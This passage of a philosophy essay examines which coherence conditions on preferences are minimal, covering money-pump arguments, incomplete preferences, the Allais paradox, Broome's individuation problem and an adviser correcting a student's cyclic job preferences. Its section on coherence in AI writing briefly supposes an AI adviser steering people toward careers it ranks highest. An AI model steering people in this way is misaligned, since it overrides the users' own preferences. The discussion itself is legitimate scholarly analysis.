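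Davidson's principle of charity also relies on the interpreter's own values. He thinks we must start by assuming that other people share our most basic concerns, such as wanting love and security and avoiding pain. Worsnip thinks assuming coherence is enough to interpret someone. If Tim intends to drink a beer and heads for the fridge, we can infer that he believes there is beer in it, even if he ought to be at a child support hearing. Lillehammer accepts Davidson's account for the sake of argument but contends that it guarantees agreement only on a limited range of basic values. How a person should weigh teaching against research is well outside that range, so Mara's adviser cannot appeal to charity to fill in her ranking with his own.

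### Coherence as a condition of having an attitude

Lee (2020), in *The Real Myth of Coherence*, argues that coherence requirements on belief and intention are not norms that people can break. Suppose someone says he intends to visit a friend at three, can get there only by taking a cab now, and has no intention of taking one. We would wonder which of these things he didn't mean. If he had said only that he wanted to visit his friend, we would not be puzzled. Lee concludes that intending the necessary means is part of the standard for whether someone intends an end. On this view, the speaker does not have the intention he claims to have, so he has not broken a rule about intentions.

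This applies only to attitudes that are active in someone's thought or action, since stored attitudes can clash. For example, a woman decides at midnight to make an omelette for breakfast, then spends the morning working to an urgent deadline and never forms an intention to break any eggs. Many philosophers would say that she has violated a coherence requirement. Lee disagrees, arguing that we can fairly criticise people for being irrational, but that it would be unfair to expect them to update every stored attitude at once. Lee therefore holds that coherence requirements apply only to active attitudes, and that active attitudes always satisfy them.

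On this view, Mara may not need a repair. Suppose that valuing is believing, as Dorsey thinks, and that she accepts that "better for her" is transitive. If she has all three posts in mind, she cannot believe all three comparisons in her cycle. An adviser who says she actively holds all three beliefs is mistaken, and he should correct his description of her rather than her beliefs. But he cannot tell from Lee's argument which belief she lacks. The argument also does not apply if valuing is a kind of wanting, since people can openly have conflicting wants.

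Preferences are harder to classify. Worsnip treats cyclic preferences much as Lee treats the man and his cab, except that he thinks people do violate coherence requirements when they are not fully aware of their attitudes. He also allows that some incoherence survives full awareness, since people can think they ought to do something and know that they do not intend to do it. He explains that they are disposed to revise one of these attitudes, but that the disposition is weak enough to fail. A critic could say the same of cyclic preferences, in which case Mara might keep all three while fully aware of them. In *What (in)coherence is not*, Fink (2022) rejects Worsnip's account altogether. He argues that it cannot assess every combination of attitudes, and that it implies that a single attitude can make someone incoherent.

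### People who determinately hold clashing values

We often describe people as having conflicting attitudes. In *Mental Conflict*, Razinsky gives the examples of Levi, who loves his mother but also hates her, and Simeon, who both wants and does not want to be respected. We easily understand both descriptions.

Harry Frankfurt, the best-known critic of ambivalence, described an ambivalent person as "volitionally inchoate and indeterminate", meaning that the person's will has not yet taken a definite form. In *Defeated Ambivalence*, Razinsky (2020) replies that this undermines Frankfurt's own account, on which an ambivalent person must fully have both conflicting attitudes. Razinsky accepts Davidson's premise that attitudes depend on their connections with one another, but argues that opposition is such a connection. In painting *The Creation of Adam*, for instance, Michelangelo may have wanted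 both to suggest that God touches human beings and to avoid suggesting it. The outstretched hands, which do not quite meet, could express both desires.

A plausible account of valuing leaves room for such conflicts. In *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, Raibley (2013) holds that people value something when they know what it is like and have a stable pro-attitude towards it that they take to represent who they are and that guides their feelings and decisions. The engineer could meet these conditions for both her work and living near her parents. She would then feel torn because she determinately valued both.

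Razinsky concedes that conflict can erode attitudes. A person who thinks that both acting and not acting would be terrible may deliberate for so long that it is no longer clear whether she believes she ought to do either. Some conflicts end this way, but that does not show that the attitudes were indeterminate from the start.

Philosophers have also argued that ambivalence is bad for people. According to *In Praise of Ambivalence*, Frankfurt and Christine Korsgaard hold that it prevents people from resolving their wills, fully affirming their choices and acting with integrity. But someone could suffer in all these ways and still have determinate values. Even if resolving her ambivalence improved her life, that would not show that it had revealed what she valued before.

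The literature on ambivalence gives less support to the claim that a cycle of preferences can be determinate. The engineer's desires concern what is good in some respect, and an option can easily be good in one respect and bad in another. Mara's preferences, by contrast, are all-things-considered judgments about the posts. A critic who thinks Mara determinately has all three preferences therefore cannot rely on the example of ambivalent people and has to appeal to Mara's own attitudes, each of which is as definite as an ordinary preference when taken separately.

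### Unknown values and indeterminate values

When we cannot tell what someone values, there may be a fact that we are missing, or there may be no fact at all. Frankfurt blurred this difference when he wrote that an ambivalent person "does not know what he really wants". Feldman and Hazlett (*In Defense of Ambivalence*) call this wording misleading because it implies that there is something to know, and on Frankfurt's view there is not.

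They give the example of Sergio, who has fun with his boyfriend David but minds that David has no patience for ideas. It may be hard to say whether Sergio loves David. He may love him on some days and not others, love some things about him and not others, or love him without much passion. In each of these cases, there is a fact about how Sergio feels, although "yes" or "no" would describe it poorly. Or there may be no fact about whether he loves David. Sergio might say and do much the same things in all of these cases.

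Mara's case is similar. Suppose the adviser shows her the cycle and she gives up her preference for the clinic over research. She now ranks research first, teaching second and the clinic third. If she already valued the posts in that order and her conflicting attitudes had hidden it, the repair revealed her existing values. One sign of this would be that she gave up the same preference however the adviser presented the cycle.

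But there may have been no fact about how she ranked the three posts, in which case the repair gave her a new ranking. She may be glad of it and live by it from then on, but the adviser did not discover it. Or she may have determinately preferred the clinic to research, as she said and as her willingness to pay $100 suggests, in which case the repair took away a preference she had. The adviser discovered what she valued only if she already had the ranking and nobody could tell.

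Opposite predictions are compatible with Mara having a hidden ranking. They show only that her behaviour is poor evidence of it. The lack of a best option suggests that there is no such ranking, at least if all three of her preferences are real. Davidson's argument doesn't support Dorsey's view, although both connect having attitudes with being coherent. If Mara is only slightly incoherent, Davidson's argument gives us no reason to doubt that her three preferences are determinate. If she is so incoherent that there is no fact about what she prefers, she has no hidden values for a repair to reveal.

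## Choosing which coherence conditions are minimal

Mara's adviser should hold her to the ban on cyclic preferences only if minimal coherence requires it. Philosophers and decision theorists have proposed many coherence conditions, and the stronger ones rule out outlooks that thoughtful people hold. Six candidates follow, in rough order of strength. A ≻ B means someone prefers A to B, A ∼ B means they are indifferent between the two, and A ≿ B means they like A at least as much as B.

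### Contradictory judgements and necessary means

The weakest condition is that nobody may judge both that *p* and that not-*p*. The nurse violated it when she believed that promotion would and would not be good for her. Dorsey gives the best argument for the condition, which is that if valuing is a kind of judging, a theory that took both judgements at face value would contradict itself. But the condition also rules out a considered outlook that a dialetheist might hold. Dialetheists think some contradictions are true, so one might knowingly accept that something both is and is not good for her. Worsnip doubts that anyone could hold both beliefs in full awareness, although a dialetheist can certainly believe that there are true contradictions in general. Few people are dialetheists, so an adviser who imposes this condition will rarely override anyone.

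The next condition, on means and ends, is that someone who wants E and believes M is necessary for E must also want M. The best support for it is Lee's example of a man who says he intends to visit a friend but does not intend to take the cab he needs to get there, since we would doubt that he meant what he said.

Worsnip points out that such a requirement holds for intentions but not for desires. A pacifist may want a war to end, believe that only an invasion would end it, and not want the invasion. The condition would make her incoherent, although her position is a familiar moral one. A defender of the condition could say that she must want the invasion in one respect, as a route to peace, but that would tell us little about what she values. None of the theories considered so far identifies valuing with intending, so Mara's adviser has no use for the condition.

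### The ban on cycles and the money pump

*Acyclicity* rules out preference cycles of any length. If X₁ ≻ X₂ ≻ … ≻ Xₙ, then Xₙ ≻ X₁ must not hold. The usual argument for it is the *money pump*, a series of trades that leaves someone with what they started with, but less money. Davidson and two colleagues published the first example in 1955.

Suppose Mara holds an offer of the teaching post, and an exploiter controls the offers of the research and clinic posts. She pays $300 to exchange teaching for research, $100 to exchange research for the clinic, and $200 to exchange the clinic for teaching. She now holds the teaching offer again but has $600 less, and the exploiter can repeat the trades.

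Mara could avoid this if she knew in advance which three offers were coming. She would foresee that if she held the clinic post when the last offer came, she would pay to exchange it for teaching. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her with teaching and less money. She prefers research to that, so she would refuse the second offer. Accepting the first offer would then leave her with research, which she prefers to teaching, so she would buy the research post and keep it.

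In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) accepts that foresight defeats the simple pump, but he presents another, developed with Wlodek Rabinowicz, that exploits people who think ahead. Mara again starts with teaching, and the exploiter offers to go away for $50. If she refuses, he will offer her the clinic post in exchange for teaching. If she refuses that too, he will offer her research in exchange for teaching. Both exchanges are free.

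Mara reasons backwards again. She would accept the last offer, because she prefers research to teaching. The second offer is therefore, in effect, a choice between the clinic and research, and she would take the clinic. That makes the first offer a choice between paying $50 to keep teaching and ending up at the clinic. She would pay up to $200 to have the teaching post rather than the clinic, so she pays the $50. But she could have kept the teaching post for free by refusing all three offers.

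She might resolve at the outset to do that. Gustafsson replies that when the last offer came, she would prefer research to teaching and the exploiter would have no further way to charge her, so she would no longer have her reason for making the plan. She might instead change her preferences and stop preferring research to teaching. But then she would have given up her cyclic preferences to avoid exploitation, which is what she should do according to the argument.

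This reply relies on what Gustafsson calls *Decision-Tree Separability*, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the person can still reach from that point. Someone who thinks a past resolution can give a person a reason to stick to it will reject the principle.

### What exploitability shows about values

Mara could object that she will never meet such an exploiter. Gustafsson replies that he is not predicting that she will lose money. He assumes that if preferences would force someone to be irrational in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation, because being rational should not depend on luck. The sum does not matter either, since it would be irrational for her to pay anything for what she could have kept for free.

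Even if this proves that Mara is irrational, it doesn't help the adviser find out what she values. The pump works only because she really has all three preferences. An exploiter who had taken $600 from her would have better evidence than the adviser that she meant what she said. If anything, the pump is evidence against a hidden ranking underlying her cyclic preferences.

The prospect of losing money gives Mara a reason to change her preferences, but it isn't evidence that they were already different.

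The pump connects better with Mara's values through her desire to keep her money, which her preferences about jobs can frustrate. This is a conflict by her own standards, but like the cycle itself, it does not show which of the three preferences to correct.

### Considered outlooks that contain cycles

Warren Quinn's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990) describes the best-known case of cyclic preferences that seem reasonable. A man agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next. Each week he may try out different settings, after which the dial returns to where it was. He may then leave it there or receive $10,000 to advance it by one setting, which he can never reverse.

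Each week it seems sensible for Quinn's self-torturer to advance one setting, because he will feel no difference and $10,000 is a lot of money. But at setting 1,000 he would have $10 million and be in such agony that he would gladly return it all to be back at 0. He therefore prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but prefers 0 to 1,000. He has made no mistake about any setting, since he has tried them. Quinn did not think the man had to give up any of these preferences. He thought the man should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though he will then prefer to go one step further.

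Gustafsson holds that the money pump shows that these preferences are irrational, and his separability principle rules out Quinn's solution. He also points out that someone drinking coffee may be unable to taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but still taste the difference between one and three. One lump and two therefore differ in taste, because only one lump tastes different from three. Similarly, the self-torturer might find that setting 480 feels the same as 500 but slightly better than 501. He would then have indirect evidence that the step from 500 to 501 makes him less comfortable.

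This weakens the case for always advancing but doesn't refute it. He could accept that the two settings differ in this indirect way and still not mind the difference, because he minds only how much pain he feels.

A person could also arrive at a cycle by following a sensible-looking rule. In an example that Gustafsson credits to Kenneth May, someone judges options on three criteria and prefers whichever is better on at least two. Suppose Mara did this, and ranked the posts as follows:

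| Criterion | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Research | Teaching | Clinic |
| Hours | Teaching | Clinic | Research |
| Colleagues | Clinic | Research | Teaching |

Suppose a woman choosing between jobs prefers whichever of two is better on at least two of three criteria: pay, hours and colleagues. Research beats teaching on pay and colleagues, teaching beats the clinic on pay and hours, and the clinic beats research on hours and colleagues. Her preferences would then form a cycle, but the cycle would follow from a policy she could explain and defend, and an adviser who removed it would be overruling that policy.

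### Transitivity

If someone prefers A to B and B to C, transitivity requires that they prefer A to C, while the ban on cycles requires only that they not prefer C to A. If Mara preferred research to teaching and teaching to the clinic, but was indifferent between research and the clinic, she would satisfy the ban but violate transitivity.

Gustafsson argues that such preferences form a cycle once small differences in money are included. Suppose Mara would still prefer research to teaching if research paid $50 less. Since she is indifferent between research and the clinic, she should prefer the clinic to the lower-paid research post. She then prefers the lower-paid research post to teaching, teaching to the clinic, and the clinic to the lower-paid research post, so the exploiter can profit by trading with her around the cycle. Gustafsson admits that the step from indifference to preference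 may seem to assume part of what he wants to prove.

Decision theorists usually state transitivity for weak preference (≿), so that it covers indifference too. This rules out the preferences of a coffee drinker who cares only about taste. She is indifferent between one lump of sugar and two, and between two and three, because she can't taste the difference, but she prefers three lumps to one. Few people would think she has failed to work out how she likes her coffee.

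The argument about the $50 also requires Mara to be indifferent between research and the clinic. If she instead cannot compare them, a loss of $50 may not change that. Gustafsson therefore needs completeness before he can establish transitivity.

### Completeness

Completeness requires that, for any two options A and B, A ≿ B or B ≿ A, so it rules out gaps such as the school leaver's between surveying and pharmacy. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) reports the common defence that "people, in the end, make choices". But someone who has to choose can pick arbitrarily, and an arbitrary choice does not show how they compare the options.

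The main argument against completeness is the *small-improvement argument*. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley (2023) gives the example of choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album when you prefer neither. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer the egg, just as you would prefer $11 to $10. But the dollar may make no difference, in which case you were not indifferent but had a gap in your preferences. Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a choice between caring for one's mother and fighting for one's country has the same structure. A slight rise in army pay would not settle the choice, and it would be odd to conclude that the person had not thought hard enough.

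People with gaps can also lose money. Someone could trade the egg for the album and then the album for the egg minus a dollar, without acting against any preference. But their preferences don't require them to make these trades. Gustafsson therefore constructs a longer series of offers in which, he argues, a person with gaps must pay at the first step. His argument assumes that it is irrational to pass up a sure outcome when doing so might lead to something worse and could not lead to anything the person prefers.

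Thornley replies that people with gaps can follow a simple policy of never choosing anything they like less than an option they have already turned down. Someone who has given up the egg would keep the album rather than accept the egg minus a dollar. He shows that the policy never makes people act against a preference if their strict preferences are transitive and they know what offers are coming. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) develops a formal rule of this kind and proves that people who follow it never accept a sure loss or miss a sure gain, even when they are uncertain what will happen.

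The policy would not let Mara act on all her cyclic preferences and still avoid the exploiter's $50 charge. She would have to refuse his last offer of research in exchange for teaching, although she prefers research. Someone with a preference gap between the two could refuse the trade without acting against a preference.

Gustafsson rejects policies like Thornley's because they violate separability. He thinks that once the egg is gone, it should not matter that one could have kept it. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) conclude instead that the success of such policies casts doubt on separability. Their view is more plausible, because it is much more obvious that a small pay rise may leave Sartre's choice unsettled than that people should ignore what they have already turned down.

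A weaker requirement allows gaps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that preferences be *coherently extendible*, which means that a person could fill in the gaps without violating transitivity or any other requirement. According to a theorem Petersen cites, preferences can be extended to a complete and transitive ordering if and only if no chain of options linked by ≿ leads back to its starting point with a strict preference along the way. Sartre's example meets this condition because either option could be ranked first. Mara's cycle and the coffee drinker's preferences do not meet it.

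### Independence and caring about risk

Independence requires that, for any chance *p* between 0 and 1, A ≿ B if and only if the person considers a gamble that gives A with chance *p* and otherwise C at least as good as the same gamble with B in place of A. The argument for it is that C is equally likely in both gambles, and if C happens, the choice between them made no difference. Together with completeness, transitivity and a technical condition called continuity, independence implies that people rank gambles by *expected utility*, the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its chance.

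The French economist Maurice Allais published a famous counterexample in 1953. In its usual form, there are 100 lottery tickets, and each gamble pays as follows:

| Gamble | 1 ticket | 10 tickets | 89 tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| 3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| 4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, because it makes them rich for certain, and gamble 4 to gamble 3, because the chances of winning are nearly the same and the prize is much larger. But gambles 1 and 2 differ only on the first 11 tickets, and on those tickets they are identical to gambles 3 and 4. No assignment of utilities fits both preferences. Write *u*(0), *u*(1) and *u*(5) for the utilities of the three prizes. Preferring gamble 1 to gamble 2 requires

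*u*(1) > 0.10*u*(5) + 0.89*u*(1) + 0.01*u*(0),

and subtracting 0.89*u*(1) from both sides gives

0.11*u*(1) > 0.10*u*(5) + 0.01*u*(0).

Preferring gamble 4 to gamble 3 requires

0.10*u*(5) + 0.90*u*(0) > 0.11*u*(1) + 0.89*u*(0),

and subtracting 0.89*u*(0) from both sides gives

0.10*u*(5) + 0.01*u*(0) > 0.11*u*(1),

which is the reverse.

Lara Buchak defends these preferences in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). She argues that people may care not only about how good and how likely each outcome is, but also about features of the gamble as a whole, such as how bad its worst outcome is. On her theory, a gamble is worth at least the utility of its worst outcome. Each possible improvement on that outcome adds to the gamble's value, weighted by a function *r* of the chance of doing at least that well. Expected utility is the special case in which *r*(*p*) = *p*. A cautious person gives the chance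 of doing better less weight than expected utility theory does, for instance with *r*(*p*) = *p*².

Suppose such a person assigns the three prizes utilities of 0, 1 and 2. Gamble 1 is worth 1. Gamble 2 offers a 99% chance of at least $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, so it is worth 0.99² + 0.10², or 0.9901. Gamble 3 is worth 0.11², or 0.0121, and gamble 4 is worth 2 × 0.10², or 0.02. So the person prefers gamble 1 to gamble 2 and gamble 4 to gamble 3, as Allais's subjects did, with a single consistent attitude to risk. Buchak thinks it is up to individuals how much weight to give security, just as it is up to them how much they want the money.

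Gustafsson has a money pump for these preferences too. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether you receive gamble 2 or gamble 3, and an exploiter offers to leave you alone for a small fee. If you refuse, he will offer, after the coin lands, to replace gamble 2 with gamble 1, or gamble 3 with gamble 4, for a larger fee. You would accept either exchange. But an even chance of gambles 1 and 4 gives the same chances as an even chance of gambles 2 and 3: 50% for $1 million, 5% for $5 million and 45% for nothing. Refusing would therefore get you the same chances and cost you the larger fee, so you pay the smaller one.

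The natural defence against a money pump is to plan ahead and keep to the plan. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (Jaffray 2013) treats a person at different times as a series of selves who cooperate, and proposes ways of choosing that prevent money pumps and keep the calculations manageable. Gustafsson would object that the later selves have no reason to cooperate. But even if he is right, the pump shows only that a cautious attitude to risk can cost a person money. An adviser who imposed independence would replace an attitude that the person has and can explain. Mara's adviser does not need to impose it, because her three preferences do not involve chance.

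### Coherence in writing on AI

AI safety researchers used these arguments to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. They reasoned that systems that violate the axioms of expected utility theory will waste resources, that advanced systems will not waste resources, and that advanced systems will therefore act as if they were maximising expected utility. Thornley objects that the theorems usually cited for the first claim do not show that violating the axioms leads to wasted resources. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, states that preferences fit an expected utility function if and only if they satisfy the axioms, and it has nothing to do with wasted resources.

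Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that this kind of coherence is neither required nor informative. They base the first claim on Thornley's and Petersen's work on completeness, and the second on the point that almost any behaviour, even doing nothing, maximises some utility function. They also warn that a system with complete preferences might steer people towards the career it ranked highest, even if they had not yet formed a preference between careers. A machine adviser of this kind would fill the gaps in Mara's preferences with its own ranking.

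Others reject the claim about completeness. John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that an agent with incomplete preferences will end up with less than it could have had. Petersen wrote partly in reply, and a commenter on his proof objected that his rule merely completes the agent's preferences at the start. Petersen's own example suggests an answer. A mule that cannot compare hay with water picks one arbitrarily and walks towards it. We can then predict where the mule will end up, but it has not come to prefer the one it picked. The objection may still matter for predicting behaviour, but it has little force if we want to know what the mule values.

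Despite these criticisms, *Math for AI safety* (2026) still gives coherence theorems as one reason to expect utility maximisers, although it calls the assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) assumes that coherence is informative and proposes to evaluate AI models by testing their choices for consistency, which requires no prior agreement on the right answers. This is a fair reply to the example of the system that does nothing, because when a tester fixes the options in advance, a model's choices may fail to fit any utility function.

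Passing such a test may still reveal little about values. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found fewer cycles in the preferences of larger language models and concluded that models' preferences become more coherent as the models grow. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) tested this by rewriting statements so that a single feature became gradually better or worse, and found the models less coherent than earlier work had suggested. Preferences can be free of cycles without responding steadily to the things that supposedly matter. Removing Mara's cycle would not guarantee that the resulting ranking reflected anything she cared about.

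### Which conditions are minimal

Minimal coherence includes only the conditions needed for there to be an answer to what someone values. A condition does not qualify just because violating it leaves a person open to exploitation. If the adviser adopted every condition supported by a money-pump argument, he would impose completeness and independence as well as the ban on cycles.

The question of which option a person values most has an answer if at least one option is *unbeaten*, meaning that the person prefers no other option to it. Every finite set of options has an unbeaten member exactly when the person's preferences contain no cycles. Without cycles, we can start with any option in the set and keep moving to one the person prefers. We can never return to an option we have left, and the set is finite, so we must eventually stop at an unbeaten option. If there is a cycle, the set of options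 in it has no unbeaten member.

None of the stronger conditions is necessary. Someone facing Sartre's choice has two unbeaten options, and it is acceptable to say that he values neither above the other. The coffee drinker also has two, since she prefers no other option to a cup with two lumps or to a cup with three. Extendibility is necessary only if we want a single ranking of all the options. Independence is not needed even for gambles, because Buchak's theory ranks them without it. The ban on contradictory judgements belongs in the minimal set if valuing is a kind of judging, for the reason Dorsey gives.

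This leaves two conditions, and only the ban on cycles affects Mara. But she needs to meet it only because the question is which post she values most. She can already tell the adviser how she compares any two posts. The self-torturer could say that he values no setting most and that this is the truth about him. Mara needs a top option because she has to choose a job, but nothing in her attitudes guarantees that she has one.

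## Describing the options: whether coherence conditions are neutral

Whether Mara's preferences form a cycle depends on how her adviser counts her options. He has treated the clinic post as a single option, whether she compares it with teaching or with research. If the post counts as a different option in each comparison, her preferences contain no cycle, and she can meet the ban without changing them. Deciding which differences make two options distinct is called *individuation of options*. The philosopher John Broome argued that transitivity rules out no preferences until someone makes this decision, and that making it involves judging which preferences are reasonable.

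### Broome's argument

Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) addresses followers of David Hume, who hold that no preference is irrational on its own, not even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. Moderate Humeans, unlike extreme ones, add that some combinations of preferences are irrational, including cycles. An adviser who hopes to correct Mara's preferences without judging the jobs takes the moderate view, because he objects only to the way her preferences combine.

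Broome's example is Maurice, who is choosing a holiday. Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him. He prefers staying home to Rome, because cities bore him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying home, because staying home would be cowardly. He denies that this is a cycle. Staying home when he could have gone to Rome is not cowardly, so he thinks it is a different option from staying home when he could have gone mountaineering. He has four options, and he ranks them like this:

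home instead of Rome ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home instead of mountaineering

Broome's argument, which he also gave in his book *Weighing Goods* (1991), has seven steps:

1. According to moderate Humeans, no preference is irrational on its own, but a cycle of preferences is.
2. Maurice's preferences among home, Rome and mountaineering form a cycle, yet he has a sensible reason for each.
3. He can avoid the cycle by counting staying home as two options.
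4. Anyone else with a cycle can do the same. So if any difference is enough to separate two options, transitivity rules out no pattern of preferences among things people can actually choose between.
5. To prevent this, someone must either refuse to count certain differences or require people to be indifferent between options that differ only in those ways.
6. Both remedies imply that certain preferences are irrational on their own, which moderate Humeans deny.
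7. Moderate Humeans must therefore become extreme Humeans or stop being Humeans.

An example shows the fourth step. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and write A/B for "A when the alternative is B". The three preferences are then A/B ≻ B/A, B/C ≻ C/B and C/A ≻ A/C. Transitivity applies only when two preferences have an option in common, and here all six options are different. It still constrains preferences between options such as A/B and C/B, but nobody has to choose between those, because A/B is available only in a choice between A and B, and C/B only in a choice between B and C.

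*Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović 2024) gives an example of what this would allow. Herb is buying shares and wants only a high return. He prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen but likes it when the alternative is Renault. If Herb may count Fiat as two options, one for each alternative, his preferences are as coherent as Maurice's.

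Broome's remedy is to count two options as distinct only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a *justifier*. The same limit can be stated as a *rational requirement of indifference*, which allows two options to be distinct without a justifier but forbids preferring either. Broome ties justifiers to goodness. If staying home really would be cowardly, that makes it worse, so Maurice may count it separately.

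But someone who saw nothing wrong with cowardice would have no reason to let Maurice do this, and would conclude that his preferences were circular. The two observers could agree about everything Maurice prefers and still disagree about whether he is incoherent. People with opposite values were supposed to be able to recognise the same incoherence, as they can with Ravi's beliefs about taxes. If Broome is right, they can do this with cyclic preferences only when they already agree on what the options are.

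The difficulty arises for independence as well as transitivity, as Broome noted. Someone who turns down a guaranteed million and then wins nothing may think this worse than simply winning nothing.

### Sen's apples

In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1993) describes a similar problem with choices. A dinner guest takes an apple when there are two left in the bowl, but takes nothing when there is only one. Decision theorists often require that if someone chooses an option from a larger set, they also choose it from any smaller set that contains it. The guest violates this condition, because she chooses an apple over nothing only when there is a second apple. But she is just being polite, since it is rude to take the last apple but not to take one of two.

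Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, describes polite choices that, unlike the guest's, form a cycle. A friend offers you one of two desserts and will eat the other herself. You would take a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But between the two apples, you would take the small one and leave her the big one.

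Sen concludes that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without looking at something beyond the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. Baccelli (2013), in *Le comportement et le concept de choix*, separates Sen's claim that every formal condition on choice has exceptions from his claim that such a condition is compelling only given assumptions about what the person prefers. Baccelli argues that Sen's examples cast doubt on the first claim but strengthen the second.

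The claim about preferences is not a problem for Mara's adviser. The guest's choices alone don't reveal her politeness, but it is still her own attitude, and an observer can learn about it by asking her. The observer doesn't have to think politeness important himself. Broome's argument is more worrying because it implies that someone has to decide which of the person's concerns are reasonable, and that facts about her are not enough to settle this.

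### Mara's clinic post

Suppose Mara says that the clinic post means something different when research is the alternative. Choosing it over research would show that she puts patients before prestige, while choosing it over teaching would show nothing of the kind. She then ranks four options:

the clinic instead of research ≻ research ≻ teaching ≻ the clinic instead of teaching

Her preferences no longer form a cycle, although she has kept all three and would still pay the same sums to exchange the posts. But all three posts are open to her, and her ranking covers only choices between two, so the adviser does not yet know which she values most. He needs to ask what it would mean to take the clinic post when she could have had either of the others. If it matters to her that she would be turning down research, she would be doing that here too, so the clinic comes first, research second and teaching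 third. If the clinic has its special meaning only when research is the sole alternative, it probably comes last. Davidson's renter similarly preferred the small house to the large one only when there was no medium one. Either answer would give the adviser a complete ranking of the three posts without his having corrected anything.

He might hope to avoid the question by ranking the clinic post in general. In Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, which Mamou applies to Maurice, the value of an option is the average value of the more specific forms it could take, weighted by how likely each form is. If *p* is the chance that Mara would be giving up research, and 1 − *p* the chance that she would be giving up teaching, then

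*V*(clinic) = *p* × *V*(clinic instead of research) + (1 − *p*) × *V*(clinic instead of teaching).

Suppose she values the four options in her ranking at 10, 8, 6 and 4. The clinic post in general is then worth 4 + 6*p*. It comes first if *p* is more than two-thirds, last if *p* is less than one-third, and between research and teaching if *p* is between the two. So its rank depends on both what she values and which offers she is likely to receive. Mamou thinks the formula would not settle Maurice's case either, because Maurice could reply that he was never evaluating staying home in general.

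The adviser also cannot use the money pump to show that the clinic post is a single option. An exploiter could still take $600 from Mara if she did not foresee his offers. Broome thinks such trades are unfair to someone like Maurice. Staying home is not cowardly while Maurice is choosing between Rome and home, but the exploiter makes it cowardly by offering him mountaineering. Broome compares this with stealing a man's shirt and selling it back to him. Filipović replies that the exploiter has no unfair advantage, since he knows nothing his victim does not. But this reply weakens the money-pump defence of transitivity. If Maurice can satisfy transitivity and still lose money, avoiding such losses is not a reason to satisfy it, at least when people describe their options this finely.

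### Letting the person decide

In *Rational preference*, Dreier (1996) hopes to show that Humeans are right about practical reason. He answers Broome by letting Maurice's own attitudes determine which differences count. We can ask Maurice whether he prefers mountaineering to staying home because he cares how choosing mountaineering relates to that particular alternative. If he never noticed the cycle in his preferences, or noticed it but does not care about the relation, Dreier considers them irrational.

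If Maurice does care, transitivity requires a further preference. He ranks home-instead-of-Rome above Rome, and Rome above mountaineering, so he must also rank home-instead-of-Rome above mountaineering. He could never face this choice, but he can imagine staying home without it being cowardly and ask whether he would prefer that to mountaineering. If he would not, his preferences violate transitivity even on his own description of the options.

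The adviser could test Mara in the same way. He would ask her to imagine the clinic post with all the meaning it has when she turns down research, and to compare it with teaching. If she still preferred teaching, she would contradict her own ranking, and the adviser would have found this out without giving any opinion about patients or prestige.

Mamou objects that people can fail Dreier's test without being irrational. Mauricette has the same three preferences as Maurice, but for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to staying home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she would rather stay home than go to Rome, because going to Italy when she could have stayed home makes her homesick. Unlike Maurice, she would not rank staying home instead of going to Rome above mountaineering. People can also pass the test by accident. Alanis is like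 Mauricette, except that she happens to rank staying home instead of going to Rome above mountaineering. That ranking has nothing to do with why her preferences form a cycle.

These examples show only that the test must concern the difference the person cites. Mauricette distinguishes two ways of going to Rome, so we should ask whether she would prefer Rome to staying home if being there did not make her homesick. Mamou anticipates this kind of reply and complains that people would have to check a great many comparisons. Describing each of ten jobs by the job it was chosen over would produce ninety options. But an adviser needs to ask only about the differences a person mentions, and Mara has mentioned one.

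Filipović's more serious objection is that Herb can pass as well. He could prefer "Fiat instead of Renault" both to Volkswagen and to "Fiat instead of Volkswagen", but his preferences would seem just as circular as before. More generally, Filipović argues that if a person's interests determine both what the options are and how they rank, the ranking will hardly ever be incoherent. Someone who ranks an option high in one comparison and low in another will usually have a reason, and that reason can be used to split the option in two.

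The example of Herb is less damaging than it seems. If his only aim is a high return, he does not care which company he turned down, so he has no reason to count Fiat as two different options, and his preferences are still cyclic. If he does care, he has some other aim, and an adviser who wants to know what he values should take it into account. In another version, Herb thinks Fiat shares will do worse than Volkswagen shares because Italy was subordinate to Germany in the Second World War. There he is mistaken about the shares and needs better information.

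Dreier's test also leaves some incoherence to repair. Quinn's self-torturer cares about pain and money, and the pain at each setting of his dial does not depend on which setting he compares it with, so he cannot split his options as Maurice does. The woman who prefers whichever job is better on at least two of pay, hours and colleagues cannot split hers either, because each job has the same pay, hours and colleagues whatever the alternative. Both have cyclic preferences even if they describe their options exactly as they like. But both can explain their preferences, so they are among the people an adviser should be most reluctant to correct.

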